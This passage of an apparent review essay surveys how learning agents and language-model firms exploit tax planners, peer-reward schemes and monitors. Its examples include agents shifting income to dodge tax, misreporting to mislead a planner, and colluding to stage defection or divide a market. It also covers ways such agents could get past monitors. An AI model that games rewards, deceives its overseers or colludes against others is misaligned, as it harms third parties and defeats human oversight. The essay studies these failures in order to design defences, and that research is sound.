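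The findings about legitimacy are the least likely to carry over to learning agents. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. They argue that payment makes punishment a less credible sign of the punisher's motives and of what the group considers right. *Punishment*, a review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishments increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from each punishment.

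A reward-maximizing learner has no reason to respond differently to equal fines from an elected punisher and one who profits, unless the punisher's identity helps it predict future rewards. Language models may be an exception because they learn from human writing, and some have shown humanlike patterns of contribution in public goods games. Other learners might cooperate as much under a planner that profits from its fines as under an impartial one, whereas people might contribute less if the planner profits.

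## How can a single participant exploit each arrangement?

Exploitation means gaining at others' expense by gaming or misusing the incentives. Agents can game a planner's rules, and a planner can raise its own score in ways that leave the agents worse off. Among peers, an agent that gives a reward can exploit the recipient, and the recipient can exploit the giver.

### Moving income to a cheaper year

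The clearest example among learning agents comes from Gather-Trade-Build, where the planner sets income taxes each year. Zheng and colleagues found that high earners learned to reduce their total tax by working more in some years than in others. In the 2020 version of their work, the most skilled worker alternates between high and low incomes.

Suppose a worker will earn 200 coins over two years and can choose when to earn them. Its total tax depends on the timing and on whether the rate falls or rises with income:

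| | 100 coins each year | 0 coins, then 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% on the first 100 coins, 10% above | 80 | 50 |
| 10% on the first 100 coins, 40% above | 20 | 50 |

Earning everything in one year saves 30 coins when the upper bracket has the lower rate, because only half the income is taxed at 40%, but it costs 30 coins when the upper bracket has the higher rate.

The gaming did not appear under the US schedule because its rates rise with income, from 10% to 37%, so alternating between low and high earnings increases the tax owed. A worker that earned 200 coins every year would owe about 91 coins over two years, while one that alternated between 0 and 400 would owe about 115.

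An agent can gain by gaming a tax schedule even if rates fall over only part of the income range. With four agents, the learned schedule's rates fell sharply above 160 coins, so a high earner could reduce its tax by earning more of its income above that point in some years. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common under this schedule than under the others, which fits that strategy but could have other causes.

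When one worker avoids tax, the others lose money, because the economy shares out all tax revenue equally. In a group of four, avoiding 30 coins of tax lowers everyone's share by 7.5, so the worker that avoids it gains 22.5 and each of the others loses 7.5. The learned taxes' gains over the Saez formula already include this effect, and the workers gamed the Saez schedule too.

Workers can game the tax this way without reporting anything false, and a planner could prevent it by taxing income averaged over several years. The simulation also makes this gaming unusually easy because the workers' utility depends on the coins they have accumulated, and they have no bills to pay in years when they earn little.

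Real tax law offers many more opportunities. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tests whether language models can find tax-avoidance strategies in it. The paper also describes work by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles in which virtual agents explore everything that a formal model of the law allows. Translating law into code is expensive, but a government could use such a search to close loopholes before taxpayers find them, and taxpayers could use the same tools to find loopholes before the government does.

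### Misleading a planner that learns

Workers that shift income take the tax rates as given, but an agent could also try to influence the incentives a planner sets later. An adaptive planner learns from what agents do, so an agent may gain by behaving differently while the planner is observing it. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

One prediction is that agents will hold back effort. Suppose a planner gives an agent a reward for meeting a cleaning target, plus 1 for each unit above it, and then raises the target to whatever the agent achieved. The effort of cleaning each unit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. If the agent cleans 10 units when the target is 5, its payoff that season is 2.5 higher than if it had cleaned 5. But every season after that, it must clean 10 units for the reward it used to get for 5, which lowers its payoff by 2.5 each time. An agent that looks more than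 one season ahead will do better by cleaning only 5.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that it weakens when a principal, the party that sets the terms, contracts with many agents. If the principal breaks its promise to an agent that has revealed its ability, later agents will stop revealing theirs, so the principal has a reason to keep its word.

Simulated agents have also overworked instead of holding back. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022), an employer infers workers' ability from their output, and observing their effort is costly. If the employer doesn't watch effort closely, a less able worker can work harder early on to look more able. All the workers increased their effort by similar amounts, so the employer could still tell them apart and wages barely changed. The employer got more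 output, and the workers had lower utility. Agents therefore hold back if the planner responds to high output by raising their targets, and overwork if it responds by raising their pay.

#### Misbehaving in order to be paid to stop

If a planner subsidizes only the agents who need an incentive to behave well, the others have a reason to pretend they need one too. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that offers larger subsidies to people who are less inclined to choose the sustainable option.

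Suppose a traveler values a day of cycling 2 more than a day of driving. The regulator pays committed drivers 3 for each day they cycle and pays cyclists nothing. If the regulator believes whatever travelers report, the cyclist can claim to be a driver and collect 3 a day for cycling as usual. If the regulator judges by behavior, the cyclist has to act like a driver to get the subsidy. By driving on 80% of days, the cyclist would lose an average of 1.6 a day and collect an average of only 0.6 from the subsidy on the other 20%.

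Araldo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on travel choices in London, with subsidies of £0, £0.10 or £0.90 depending on the traveler's inferred profile. Imitating another profile benefited travelers when the regulator believed reports immediately, but left them worse off when the regulator had to infer profiles from behavior. Their upper limit on the gain from imitation is also lower when profiles are harder to tell apart, so a regulator that classifies people less accurately may be harder to manipulate.

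These results are less reassuring for learning agents. The limit on the gain rises with the number of interactions, so the proof rules out profitable manipulation only in the early rounds. The model assumes that a manipulator imitates one profile consistently, and it excludes agents that plan ahead using reinforcement learning. Such an agent could misbehave just enough to be misclassified and then cycle on as many days as possible without losing the subsidy.

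#### Hiding what the planner needs to know

MetaGrad has to read every agent's parameters, and an agent's owner could refuse to share them or supply false ones. If the planner learned from the agents' behavior instead, an agent could distort its own.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate how much damage such distortion can do. A leader and a follower both contribute toward a target that only the follower knows. Both lose if they miss it, and contributing is costly. The leader estimates the target from the follower's actions and contributes more when its estimate is higher. The table applies their model to a true target of 1, with a leader that takes the follower's behavior at face value and cares equally about the follower's contribution and the shortfall:

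| Target the follower pretends to have | Leader's contribution | Follower's contribution | Follower's cost | Leader's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.309 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 1.000 |

The follower gains from a small exaggeration because the leader contributes more. A large exaggeration leaves the follower worse off because it has to keep acting as if the target were 2.

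Güçlü and colleagues limit the total amount by which the follower can depart from its honest response. If it can't depart at all, the leader's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. If the limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so can the leader's loss, and no learning rule of the kind they study can guarantee anything better. A little manipulation can even help the leader if it offsets a bias in the leader's estimates.

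One defense is for the planner to respond more slowly. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the planner keeps each set of incentives fixed for a block of rounds and learns only from the first round of the block. The delay makes manipulation less attractive to an agent that discounts future rewards. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per round, a benefit of 1 that arrives 20 rounds later is worth 0.12 now. But the delay also makes the planner slower to correct its own mistakes.

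Yang and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual concern about whether agents report truthfully doesn't generally apply to simulations with reinforcement learners. In a social dilemma, for instance, everyone may already know the payoffs, and an agent's preferences change as the planner changes its rewards. This argument is reasonable for their experiments, but separately owned agents would have extrinsic rewards that the planner might not know. Agents can also game a planner without misreporting anything, as the income-shifting workers did.

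Ordinary learners may be less likely to mislead a planner like MetaGrad. They maximize reward within an episode, while MetaGrad updates its incentives between episodes, so they are not rewarded for influencing the next update. Agents that anticipate how others learn, as LIO agents do, could in principle apply the same method to the planner.

### When the planner inflates its own score

A planner can fail even when every agent is honest. In one training run on Gather-Trade-Build, Yang and colleagues found that MetaGrad raised measured welfare at first by making incomes equal, and production then collapsed.

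The planner's score was productivity multiplied by equality. Taxes change equality as soon as the revenue is redistributed, but they change productivity only after the workers adjust. In the earlier example of four workers who earn 20, 40, 100 and 240 coins, the score without taxes was 160. A 100% tax shared equally would raise equality to 1 and the score to 400, before anyone changed their behavior. If the workers then cut their output by three-quarters, the score would fall to 100, lower than with no tax.

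The run followed a similar course:

| Episode | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1,300 | High taxes on skilled workers made incomes almost equal, and measured welfare peaked |
| About 8,900 | Productivity reached its lowest point |
| 25,000 to 100,000 | Productivity recovered while equality stayed roughly constant |

Workers earned less before redistribution at the early peak than at episode 100,000. By then the planner had adopted a tax schedule similar to the US one, but with much lower rates on incomes between 39 and 84 coins.

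MetaGrad looks only one update ahead, but output fell over thousands of episodes. The workers had also trained in an economy without taxes, so there was already plenty of income to redistribute when the planner was introduced. In runs where workers started untrained, welfare rose at first while equality fell, because the workers were still learning to produce.

The score at episode 1,300 was accurate for that episode but poorly predicted the taxes' later effects. A planner would avoid this mistake by waiting for workers to adapt before evaluating a schedule. The evidence comes from a single run, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

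### Paying a partner to cooperate while defecting

Under peer incentives, an agent can use payments to get cooperation without offering any in return. Yang and colleagues (2020) paired an LIO agent, which learns to pay others, with an ordinary learner that could receive payments but not make them. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs. The possible outcomes, before payments, include these:

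| | LIO agent | Ordinary learner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Only the ordinary learner cooperates | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Two LIO agents reached a total close to −2. When only one agent in the pair used LIO, the total ended near −3, because that agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. Its partner couldn't reward it for cooperating, so it had no reason to. Jackson and Wilkie's theory of side payments predicts the same behavior from the only player able to make promises.

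How badly the ordinary learner fared depended on the size of the incentive it received. Defecting gains it 1, so the incentive had to be above 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. At just over 1, the learner would end up with about −2, the same as if both had defected, while the LIO agent would improve from −2 to 0. At the maximum incentive of 3, both would end up with 0. The incentive was not deducted from the LIO agent's own reward in this test, so the agent had no reason to keep it low. If an incentive of just over 1 had been deducted, the LIO agent would still have ended up with about −1, which is better than under mutual defection.

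The payments therefore left the pair better off than under mutual defection but worse off than under mutual cooperation. A planner scored on welfare would have had a reason to make both agents cooperate.

### Can agents protect themselves by refusing payment?

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, proposes a way to measure exploitation:

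exploitation = the larger of 0 and (return when learning independently − return when learning with peer incentives)

The second return includes any payments received. An agent counts as exploited if it would have earned more by ignoring the payments and learning from its extrinsic reward alone.

This measure misses some unfair outcomes. In the mixed pair above, an ordinary learner that received 1.1 for cooperating would end with −1.9, compared with −2 if it had learned independently. Its exploitation score would be zero, even though its partner took almost all the gain. If the payments stopped and the learner kept cooperating, it would end with −3 and its score would be 1.

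Chelărescu was mainly concerned about that second possibility. An agent learns to cooperate because another agent rewards it, and the other agent then keeps more for itself by reducing the reward. The recipient continues to cooperate for little or no reward until it learns to stop.

To test this, Chelărescu used two-agent Escape Room, where one agent must pull a lever so that the other can leave, but cut the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1. With a reward of 10, independent learners both went to the closed door and lost 1 each. An unpaid puller also loses 1, so it would have done no worse than an independent learner and would not have counted as exploited. With a reward of 1.1, independent learners stayed where they were and ended with 0, so an unpaid puller would do worse than they did.

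One LIO agent learned to leave through the door and keep the whole reward. The other continued to pull the lever after the payments stopped, which left it worse off than if it had learned alone.

Chelărescu then gave each agent an action that rejected any payment sent to it. The sender still lost the amount of a rejected payment, which was meant to teach it to make acceptable offers. This prevented exploitation, but the agents stopped cooperating and both ended with 0.

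The choice of reward made it very hard for the agents to find a fair deal. Pulling the lever costs 1 and opening the door is worth 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both better off. Agents that are still exploring will often miss such a narrow range. With the original reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would work. The result therefore doesn't show that a right to refuse payments generally prevents cooperation.

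#### When the payer loses

Chelărescu found that in Cleanup, the LIO agent harvesting apples ended with about −60, while the agent it paid to clean the river ended with about +100. Independent learners each got about +5, so the harvester's exploitation score was 65. When the harvester tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. A right to reject payments doesn't help the harvester, because it is the one paying.

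Chelărescu kept LIO's original settings, which probably explain much of this loss. Under those settings, the harvester learned as if payments barely reduced its reward, but its final score subtracted the payments in full. A harvester that collected 40 apples and paid the maximum of 2 at each of the 50 steps would end with −60, and its partner would receive 100.

#### False reports between peers

A participant can also exploit peer methods that rely on reports by reporting falsely. DRIVE, for example, transfers a defector's gain to its victim. A defector that earned 4 would normally report it and lose all 4, but if it reported 0, it would keep the full amount.

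An agent that poses as a victim could do even more harm. When two agents both cooperate and earn 3, neither should have to give the other any reward. But if one falsely claims a recent average of 0, the rule takes 3 from its honest partner and leaves the liar with 6. DRIVE's agents don't learn to lie, so an owner would have to modify its agent to do this.

### How far the damage spreads

When one agent games a planner, the loss is usually spread across the group. In a group of four workers, when one avoided 30 coins of tax, each of the others lost 7.5. In a group of 100, each of the others would lose only 0.3, and the worker who avoided the tax would keep 29.7 of the 30. In a larger group, then, each victim has less reason to object and the gamer has slightly more to gain.

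A mistake by the planner, or misuse of it, affects everyone at once. In the MetaGrad run, the same tax schedule reduced output across the economy. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future large-scale version of their planner to increase inequality and present the result as an AI system's decision. They recommend that any policy built on such simulations use code that others can inspect. However, a single correction to the planner, such as averaging income over several years, also protects everyone.

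A misused peer channel harms only the agents it reaches. In the mixed pair, one agent exploited the ordinary learner, but another pair playing the same game would not have been affected. An agent may also be able to refuse payments or stop cooperating, depending on who controls its rewards. But each agent has to protect itself, and refusing can mean giving up good deals along with bad ones. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its power to pay. They suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward.

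The harm from exploiting peers stays limited to a few agents only if agents differ. If thousands of owners use the same payment method with the same bad setting, all their agents could overpay in the same way, much as one bad tax schedule hurts every worker. Several agents could also coordinate to manipulate a planner or their peers, which may succeed where one agent would fail.

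## How does each arrangement hold up when participants collude?

Participants collude when they coordinate to gain at others' expense. Collusion may hurt the planner, if agents work together to draw payments they would not otherwise get, or outsiders, such as customers who pay more because sellers have agreed to keep prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the "boundary problem" of distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation among the field's open challenges. The two are hard to tell apart because they can involve the same behavior.

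Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are rival sellers. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting. The sellers earn 6 in total if both keep prices high and 2 if both undercut. The payoff table leaves out the buyers. If high prices cost the buyers 5, the sellers gain 4, but sellers and buyers together lose 1. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, therefore define collusion partly by its effect on third parties. The players must earn more than they would by competing, and someone outside the game must end up worse off.

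Under this definition, a planner can cause collusion. If its score counted only the two sellers' returns, it would learn to stop them from undercutting each other.

### Defecting together to get paid

The following illustration shows how agents could collude against a planner. The planner pays each agent 1.5 for cooperating, but only while defection is common. Two agents could cooperate unaided and earn 3 each per round. Instead, they agree to defect for one round, which costs each of them 2, and the planner starts paying. Each then earns 4.5 per round and is ahead after two paid rounds. If the planner stops paying after four rounds, the pair can defect again and restart the payments. Each five-round cycle compares with steady cooperation like this:

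| Total over five rounds | Steady cooperation | Staged defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's extrinsic reward | 15 | 13 |
| Payments to each agent | 0 | 6 |
| Each agent's total | 15 | 19 |
| Planner's spending | 0 | 12 |

Neither agent gains by breaking the agreement in any single round. An agent that cooperates alone in the defection round earns 0 instead of 1, and an agent that defects in a paid round earns 4 instead of 4.5.

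A revenue-neutral rule removes the pair's gain if the planner deals only with those two agents. The planner can then give one agent only what it takes from the other, so regardless of the transfers, their total is 2 when they defect and 6 when they cooperate.

In a larger group, the money can come from other members. Suppose there are ten agents in five pairs, and the planner pays any pair that has recently defected by charging the other eight agents 0.375 each. The colluding pair gains 8 over each cycle, as before, and the other eight lose 12 in total. The incentives still sum to zero across the group, so checking that the budget balances would not reveal the collusion.

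If the planner fined defection, the pair would have no reason to stage it. Baumann and colleagues' planner switched from rewards to fines as cooperation spread, but it relied on rewards early on, when defection was common and staging it would earn the pair the most.

None of the experiments described so far tested colluding agents against MetaGrad, LOPT or the AI Economist's planner, or against peer methods such as LIO and DRIVE, so it is unknown how often learning agents would discover such a scheme. As when a single agent misleads a planner, ordinary learners are more likely to find it if the planner responds within an episode than if it changes payments only between episodes.

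### Rules that are safe against one agent but not two

Economic theory is clearer about collusion when the planner asks agents for information. In the earlier example, two agents have a river that costs 5 to clean. The planner cleans it if their reported values total at least 5 and charges each agent 5 minus the other's report, so neither gains by lying alone.

Suppose cleaning the river costs 5 and each agent values a clean river at 2. If both are honest, the river stays dirty and nobody pays. If both claim 4, the planner cleans the river and charges each agent 1, so each gains 1. The planner has to cover the remaining 3, and society spends 5 on something worth 4. Each agent's lie lowers only the other's payment, so neither could save money by being honest.

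Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that rules of this kind are vulnerable to coalitions whose members share their information. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, asked what a planner can achieve if colluders don't know each other's values. In their model, a third party proposes a joint plan to two agents, specifying what each will report to the planner and how much one will pay the other. The planner loses nothing by considering only rules that leave the agents no reason to adopt such a plan.

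A planner's loss from using a collusion-proof rule depends on how closely the agents' values are related. If the values are independent, the rule causes no additional loss. If they are correlated and the agents act separately, the planner can check each report against the other and reach the efficient outcome without knowing the values. Colluding agents can coordinate their reports to defeat this check, so the planner must sometimes provide an inefficient amount of the public good to keep them honest.

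When the correlation is almost perfect, the loss nearly disappears again. Laffont and Martimort show that the planner can then refuse to provide anything when the reports differ. This breaks up the coalition, and society loses little because the values almost always match. The difficult cases are therefore those with intermediate correlation, which probably include many social dilemmas. Neighbors on a polluted river, for instance, suffer similar but not identical harm.

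Another defense is to ask for less information. Hagen (2023) studies a buyer that wants many identical units from suppliers whose costs it doesn't know. If the suppliers can trade money and units among themselves, the buyer can rule out manipulation only by offering a fixed price per unit, which means it can't adjust the price to the costs they report. Similarly, a fixed fine for each defection leaves agents no reports to coordinate, but the planner must then learn the size of the harm some other way.

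### When the planner takes sides

Agents can also collude with whoever supervises them. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organization with a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and a worker at the bottom. The supervisor inspects a sample of the worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces. If the principal can see all payments, it can give the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

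This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. The worker earns more if the supervisor reports fewer faults, and the two can share the difference. In Tirole's example, where the principal has no other evidence of quality, the reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

A planner that fines defection is also vulnerable to collusion if it relies on a monitor. An agent facing a fine of 3 would pay the monitor up to 3 to keep quiet. To prevent this, the planner could pay the monitor 3 for each defection it reports, but the monitor would then profit from defection and might invent cases. Alam and Rai found that, among people, paying those who punish can also reduce cooperation.

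Bribes can also come before the inspection. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. The lack of a report then looks the same as when an honest supervisor finds nothing.

Bribes don't work on a learned planner that maximizes welfare, so the vulnerability lies with whoever sets its objective or can replace it. The closest example is in the LLM Economist simulation, where two of three workers kept voting each other into office at the third's expense. They didn't need hidden payments because they controlled the appointment.

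Tirole argues that organizations respond to the danger of such coalitions by keeping working relationships short and relying on impersonal rules. Idowu and colleagues likewise describe agencies that rotate staff so that regulators don't become too close to an industry. Rotating learned planners would do little if each replacement were a copy of the same program. Impersonal rules would work better, because a published formula, like the one Oin and colleagues derived from their neural planner, leaves no room for exceptions for favored agents, although a coalition could still exploit it.

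### Paying a rival not to compete

Peer incentives already let agents pay each other, so agents don't need a hidden channel for side payments. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) analyze what happens when users set these payments. Each user first chooses how much their agent will pay the others for each combination of actions. The agents, which are no-regret learners, then play many rounds and learn from their rewards, including the payments.

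Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when only two players are affected, both do at least as well in any equilibrium of the users' choices as they would without payments. A player who would otherwise lose can cancel the arrangement by returning whatever it receives and making no other payments. With more players, someone harmed by payments between two others may have no affordable way to cancel them.

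Collusion in an auction can leave an outsider, the seller, with nothing. Suppose bidder A values an item at 10 and bidder B values it at 6. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 6. But A's user can have A's agent pay B's agent 0.1 whenever A bids 10 and B bids zero. The user also makes A's agent pay B a large penalty for any bid other than 10, so A's agent learns to always bid 10. B's agent can't win without overpaying, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 0.1, and A gets the item without paying the seller anything.

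In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and without payments, A typically learns to win with a bid of about 6. If A alone makes payments, its best policy is to pay B half of B's value, or 3, whenever B bids zero. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and 3, and B sometimes wins. Applying the formulas in the paper to these values gives the following averages per auction:

| | A gets | B gets | Seller gets | Total |
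| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payments | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Second-price auction, A pays 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| First-price auction, A pays 3 | 4.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |

The second row is an approximate equilibrium, and a similar one exists for any number of bidders if the top two values differ. The third row shows what A can achieve alone. In every equilibrium of the two-bidder first-price auction, both bidders are better off than without payments. Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 first-price auctions with standard learning algorithms, and the results closely matched the formulas.

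The second-price auction also shows why total welfare can fail to reveal collusion. The total stays at 10, while the seller's entire revenue goes to the bidders. In the first-price auction, the total falls because B, who values the item less, wins about 22% of the time. Across all possible values, this loss is at most about 9% of total welfare, even though the seller always loses more than half its revenue.

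These results assume that users commit to a fixed payment policy for long enough that the agents can adapt. LIO agents adjust their payments as they learn, but they have the same motive to pay a rival to bid low, since they value others' actions only by the effect on their own return. DRIVE would instead help sellers by making undercutting unprofitable, because its exchange rule swaps two sellers' payoffs when one undercuts the other. A method that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma for two agents sharing a river also does so for two sellers in the same market.

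### Collusion that nobody agreed to

Learning agents can collude without payments or messages. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the classical theory of coalitions doesn't cover collusion that arises from learning itself. In the best-known case, an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learning sellers learned to charge high prices and retaliate when a rival undercut them.

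The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show why retaliation deters undercutting. A seller that undercuts earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If its rival responds with a one-round price war, both earn 1 instead of 3 in the next round, a loss of 2. Undercutting therefore leaves the seller no better off if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Sivachandran and Paleja tried to remove the retaliation. Their method, CURB, has two parts:

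- It lowers an agent's reward according to how differently the agent behaves after a rival has undercut it and after a rival has not.
- It adds invented experiences to the agent's training, in which the agent undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates.

On a collusion scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits, two sellers scored 0.88 without CURB and less than 0.01 with it. CURB's reward penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and its invented experiences alone barely helped. CURB also worked with three sellers when the penalty was stronger, but the mathematical guarantee covers only two sellers and only the first part of the method.

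Retaliation also sustains useful cooperation, as the tit-for-tat company did in the data-sharing game. Removing all retaliation would take away one of the few ways peers can keep one another honest. Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer choose which actions count as defection, so that CURB targets only retaliation that harms outsiders, but the designer then has to solve the boundary problem in advance. Sellers also have no reason to install a method that lowers their profits, so someone would have to require it.

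### Can a learned planner break up a cartel?

A platform that controls what customers see has more power over sellers. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform to set a price limit and hide any seller that charged more. The platform was scored on consumer surplus, which is how much buyers gain from their purchases, so it gained nothing from the sellers' profits. The two sellers were Q-learners with a cost of 1 per unit and five prices to choose from.

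In each training episode, the sellers had 50,000 steps to adapt to the platform's rule before the platform received any score. The platform trained this way raised consumer surplus almost to its maximum, with both sellers visible and charging the lowest available price that covered their costs. Platforms scored at every step did no better than the best hand-written rule. The delay that hampered planners in Escape Room therefore matters here too.

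The learned rules could fail badly when conditions changed. When the sellers' costs rose to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed price limit reduced consumer surplus to zero because sellers could no longer sell at a profit. Brero and colleagues made the platform more robust by letting the limit depend on current prices and including random prices in its training. The platform also learned well without the sellers' internal data, which MetaGrad's planner needs.

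Learned regulation doesn't always help. Brero and colleagues describe an earlier study of electricity markets by Abada and Lambin, in which welfare was lower under a learned regulator than under collusion.

#### Language models that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested rules for language models that ran two competing firms. Each firm chose how much of two goods to produce, and the firms could collude by each taking over one good. The researchers compared no regulation, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a monitor that issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profits. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, with 90 runs per condition:

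| | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitor with sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had no reliable effect, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Sanctions reduced the average grade in all six combinations of models. Mixing different models did not reliably prevent collusion, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports from this work.

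The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers graded collusion by the same two measures the monitor used: how far each firm specialized and how completely one firm dominated each good. Firms could improve on both by each producing some of both goods, even if they kept total output low and prices high. Their profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from the fines. The researchers also set the monitor's thresholds and penalties by hand and fixed them before the main experiment, instead of using a learned planner, so the firms never faced a regulator that adapted to them.

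The firms could not talk to each other either, unlike some of the sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025). Agents that can communicate could agree on ways to avoid the monitor's thresholds, but they would also have more to reveal to it. Idowu and colleagues propose exploiting this by giving immunity to the first agent that reports a cartel and supplies evidence. If each member gains 5 from collusion but faces a fine of 20 if another member reports it, a member that expects to be reported does better by reporting first.

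Such penalties work only if they follow the agent that earned them. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could make a small change to a penalized agent and release it under a new name with a clean record.

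## Who may change rewards, and can that power be shared?

A fine deters an agent only if someone has the authority to impose it. In simulations, experimenters have that authority over every agent because they run the training. When agents belong to different people and companies, the owners would have to give someone that authority, or a government would have to impose it.

A planner controls the incentives it sends, and so does each agent under LIO, the method in which agents learn to reward one another. Other arrangements give the agents on the receiving end more say. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose transfers of reward that any other agent can veto. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study agents that commit in advance to share a fixed proportion of their rewards.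 Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents learn how much to share. The table compares what these and the earlier methods assume:

| Method | What the incentive-setter observes | Needs agents' parameters? | Who pays | Can agents refuse? | Who chose the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baumann and colleagues' planner | Actions and rewards | Yes, or estimates | Planner, or agents if revenue-neutral | No | Designer |
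| MetaGrad | State, actions and rewards | Yes, or imitations of the agents | Planner | No | Designer |
| IQ-Flow | State, actions and rewards | No | Planner | No | Designer |
| LOPT | State, actions and rewards | No | Agents, through taxes | No | Designer |
| AI Economist | Holdings and trades, but not skill | No | Agents, through taxes | No | Designer |
| Ivanov and colleagues' contracts | State and actions | Only during training | Outside principal | No veto, but payments are never negative | Designer |
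| LIO | Own view and others' actions | Yes, or estimates | Giver, as a penalty in training | No | Each agent pursues its own return |
| DRIVE | Neighbors' reported rewards | No | Agents | No | Designer, who fixed the payment rule |
| Formal contracts | State and actions | No | Agents | Yes, any agent can veto | Each agent pursues its own return |
| Fixed reward sharing | Rewards | No | Agents | Only before committing | Designer |
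| D3C | Rewards | No | Agents | They can keep their own rewards | Designer |

An agent can keep its parameters private and still have no control over its rewards. Guresti and colleagues argue that once separately trained agents share an environment, it will be unrealistic to assume full control over their parameters and learning. Their planner, IQ-Flow, doesn't need that control, but it needs a channel for adding to each agent's reward. Baumann and colleagues suggest policies to encourage developers to build agents with transparent intentions and simple ways to receive rewards and punishments. Such channels would make planners more practical, but anyone who gained control of them would also gain power over the agents.

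A planner also needs a settled definition of welfare. If it defines welfare as the sum of the agents' rewards, the result depends on how each owner scales its agent's rewards. Suppose the owner of one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma multiplies all its rewards by 10. The agent's preferences don't change, but the total reward is now 33 if both agents cooperate and 40 if only that agent defects. A planner that maximizes the sum would then encourage that agent to defect while its partner cooperates.

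The definition of welfare affected the taxes that the AI Economist set. With four workers, Zheng and colleagues found similar tax schedules for their two measures of welfare. With ten, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximized equality times productivity. The AI Economist taxed everyone at the same rates, but Zheng and colleagues note that richer data could allow a planner to tax each person individually, which they expect to need robust debate.

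LIO needs no definition of welfare, but it assumes that every agent may alter every other agent's reward. A group of ten therefore needs 90 incentive channels, compared with 10 for a planner. Yang and colleagues (2020) suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the other agents' behavior. An agent can have reason to refuse even a positive reward, because it may keep up the new behavior after the rewards stop, as in Chelărescu's experiment.

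### Changing a training signal or paying an owner

In the published reviews of LIO from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer asked what the "currency of reward" might be in the real world and which of LIO's assumptions would fail there. Gemp and colleagues raise the related objection that LIO agents create extra reward for their peers with no explanation of where it comes from.

In a simulation, a reward is a number that the training program passes to the agent's learning rule. Anyone with access to that program can change the number for free. Someone without access can pay the agent's owner, but the owner then decides whether to retrain the agent.

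Suppose the rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma are money paid to the agents' owners, and a planner pays an owner an extra 1.5 each time its agent cooperates. If the owner adds these payments to the agent's training reward, the agent learns to cooperate, just as if the planner had changed the reward directly. If the owner leaves the training reward alone, the agent keeps defecting and the owner earns 0.5 less per round than if the agent cooperated. A selfish owner therefore has a reason to add the payments to the training reward, but may be slow to notice this or may find another way to collect the money.

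This matters most for methods that predict how an incentive will change an agent's learning, such as Baumann and colleagues' planner, MetaGrad and LIO. A payment to the owner affects the agent's learning only through the owner's decision, which these methods don't model. A planner that sets an incentive, waits and measures the result doesn't need to model that decision.

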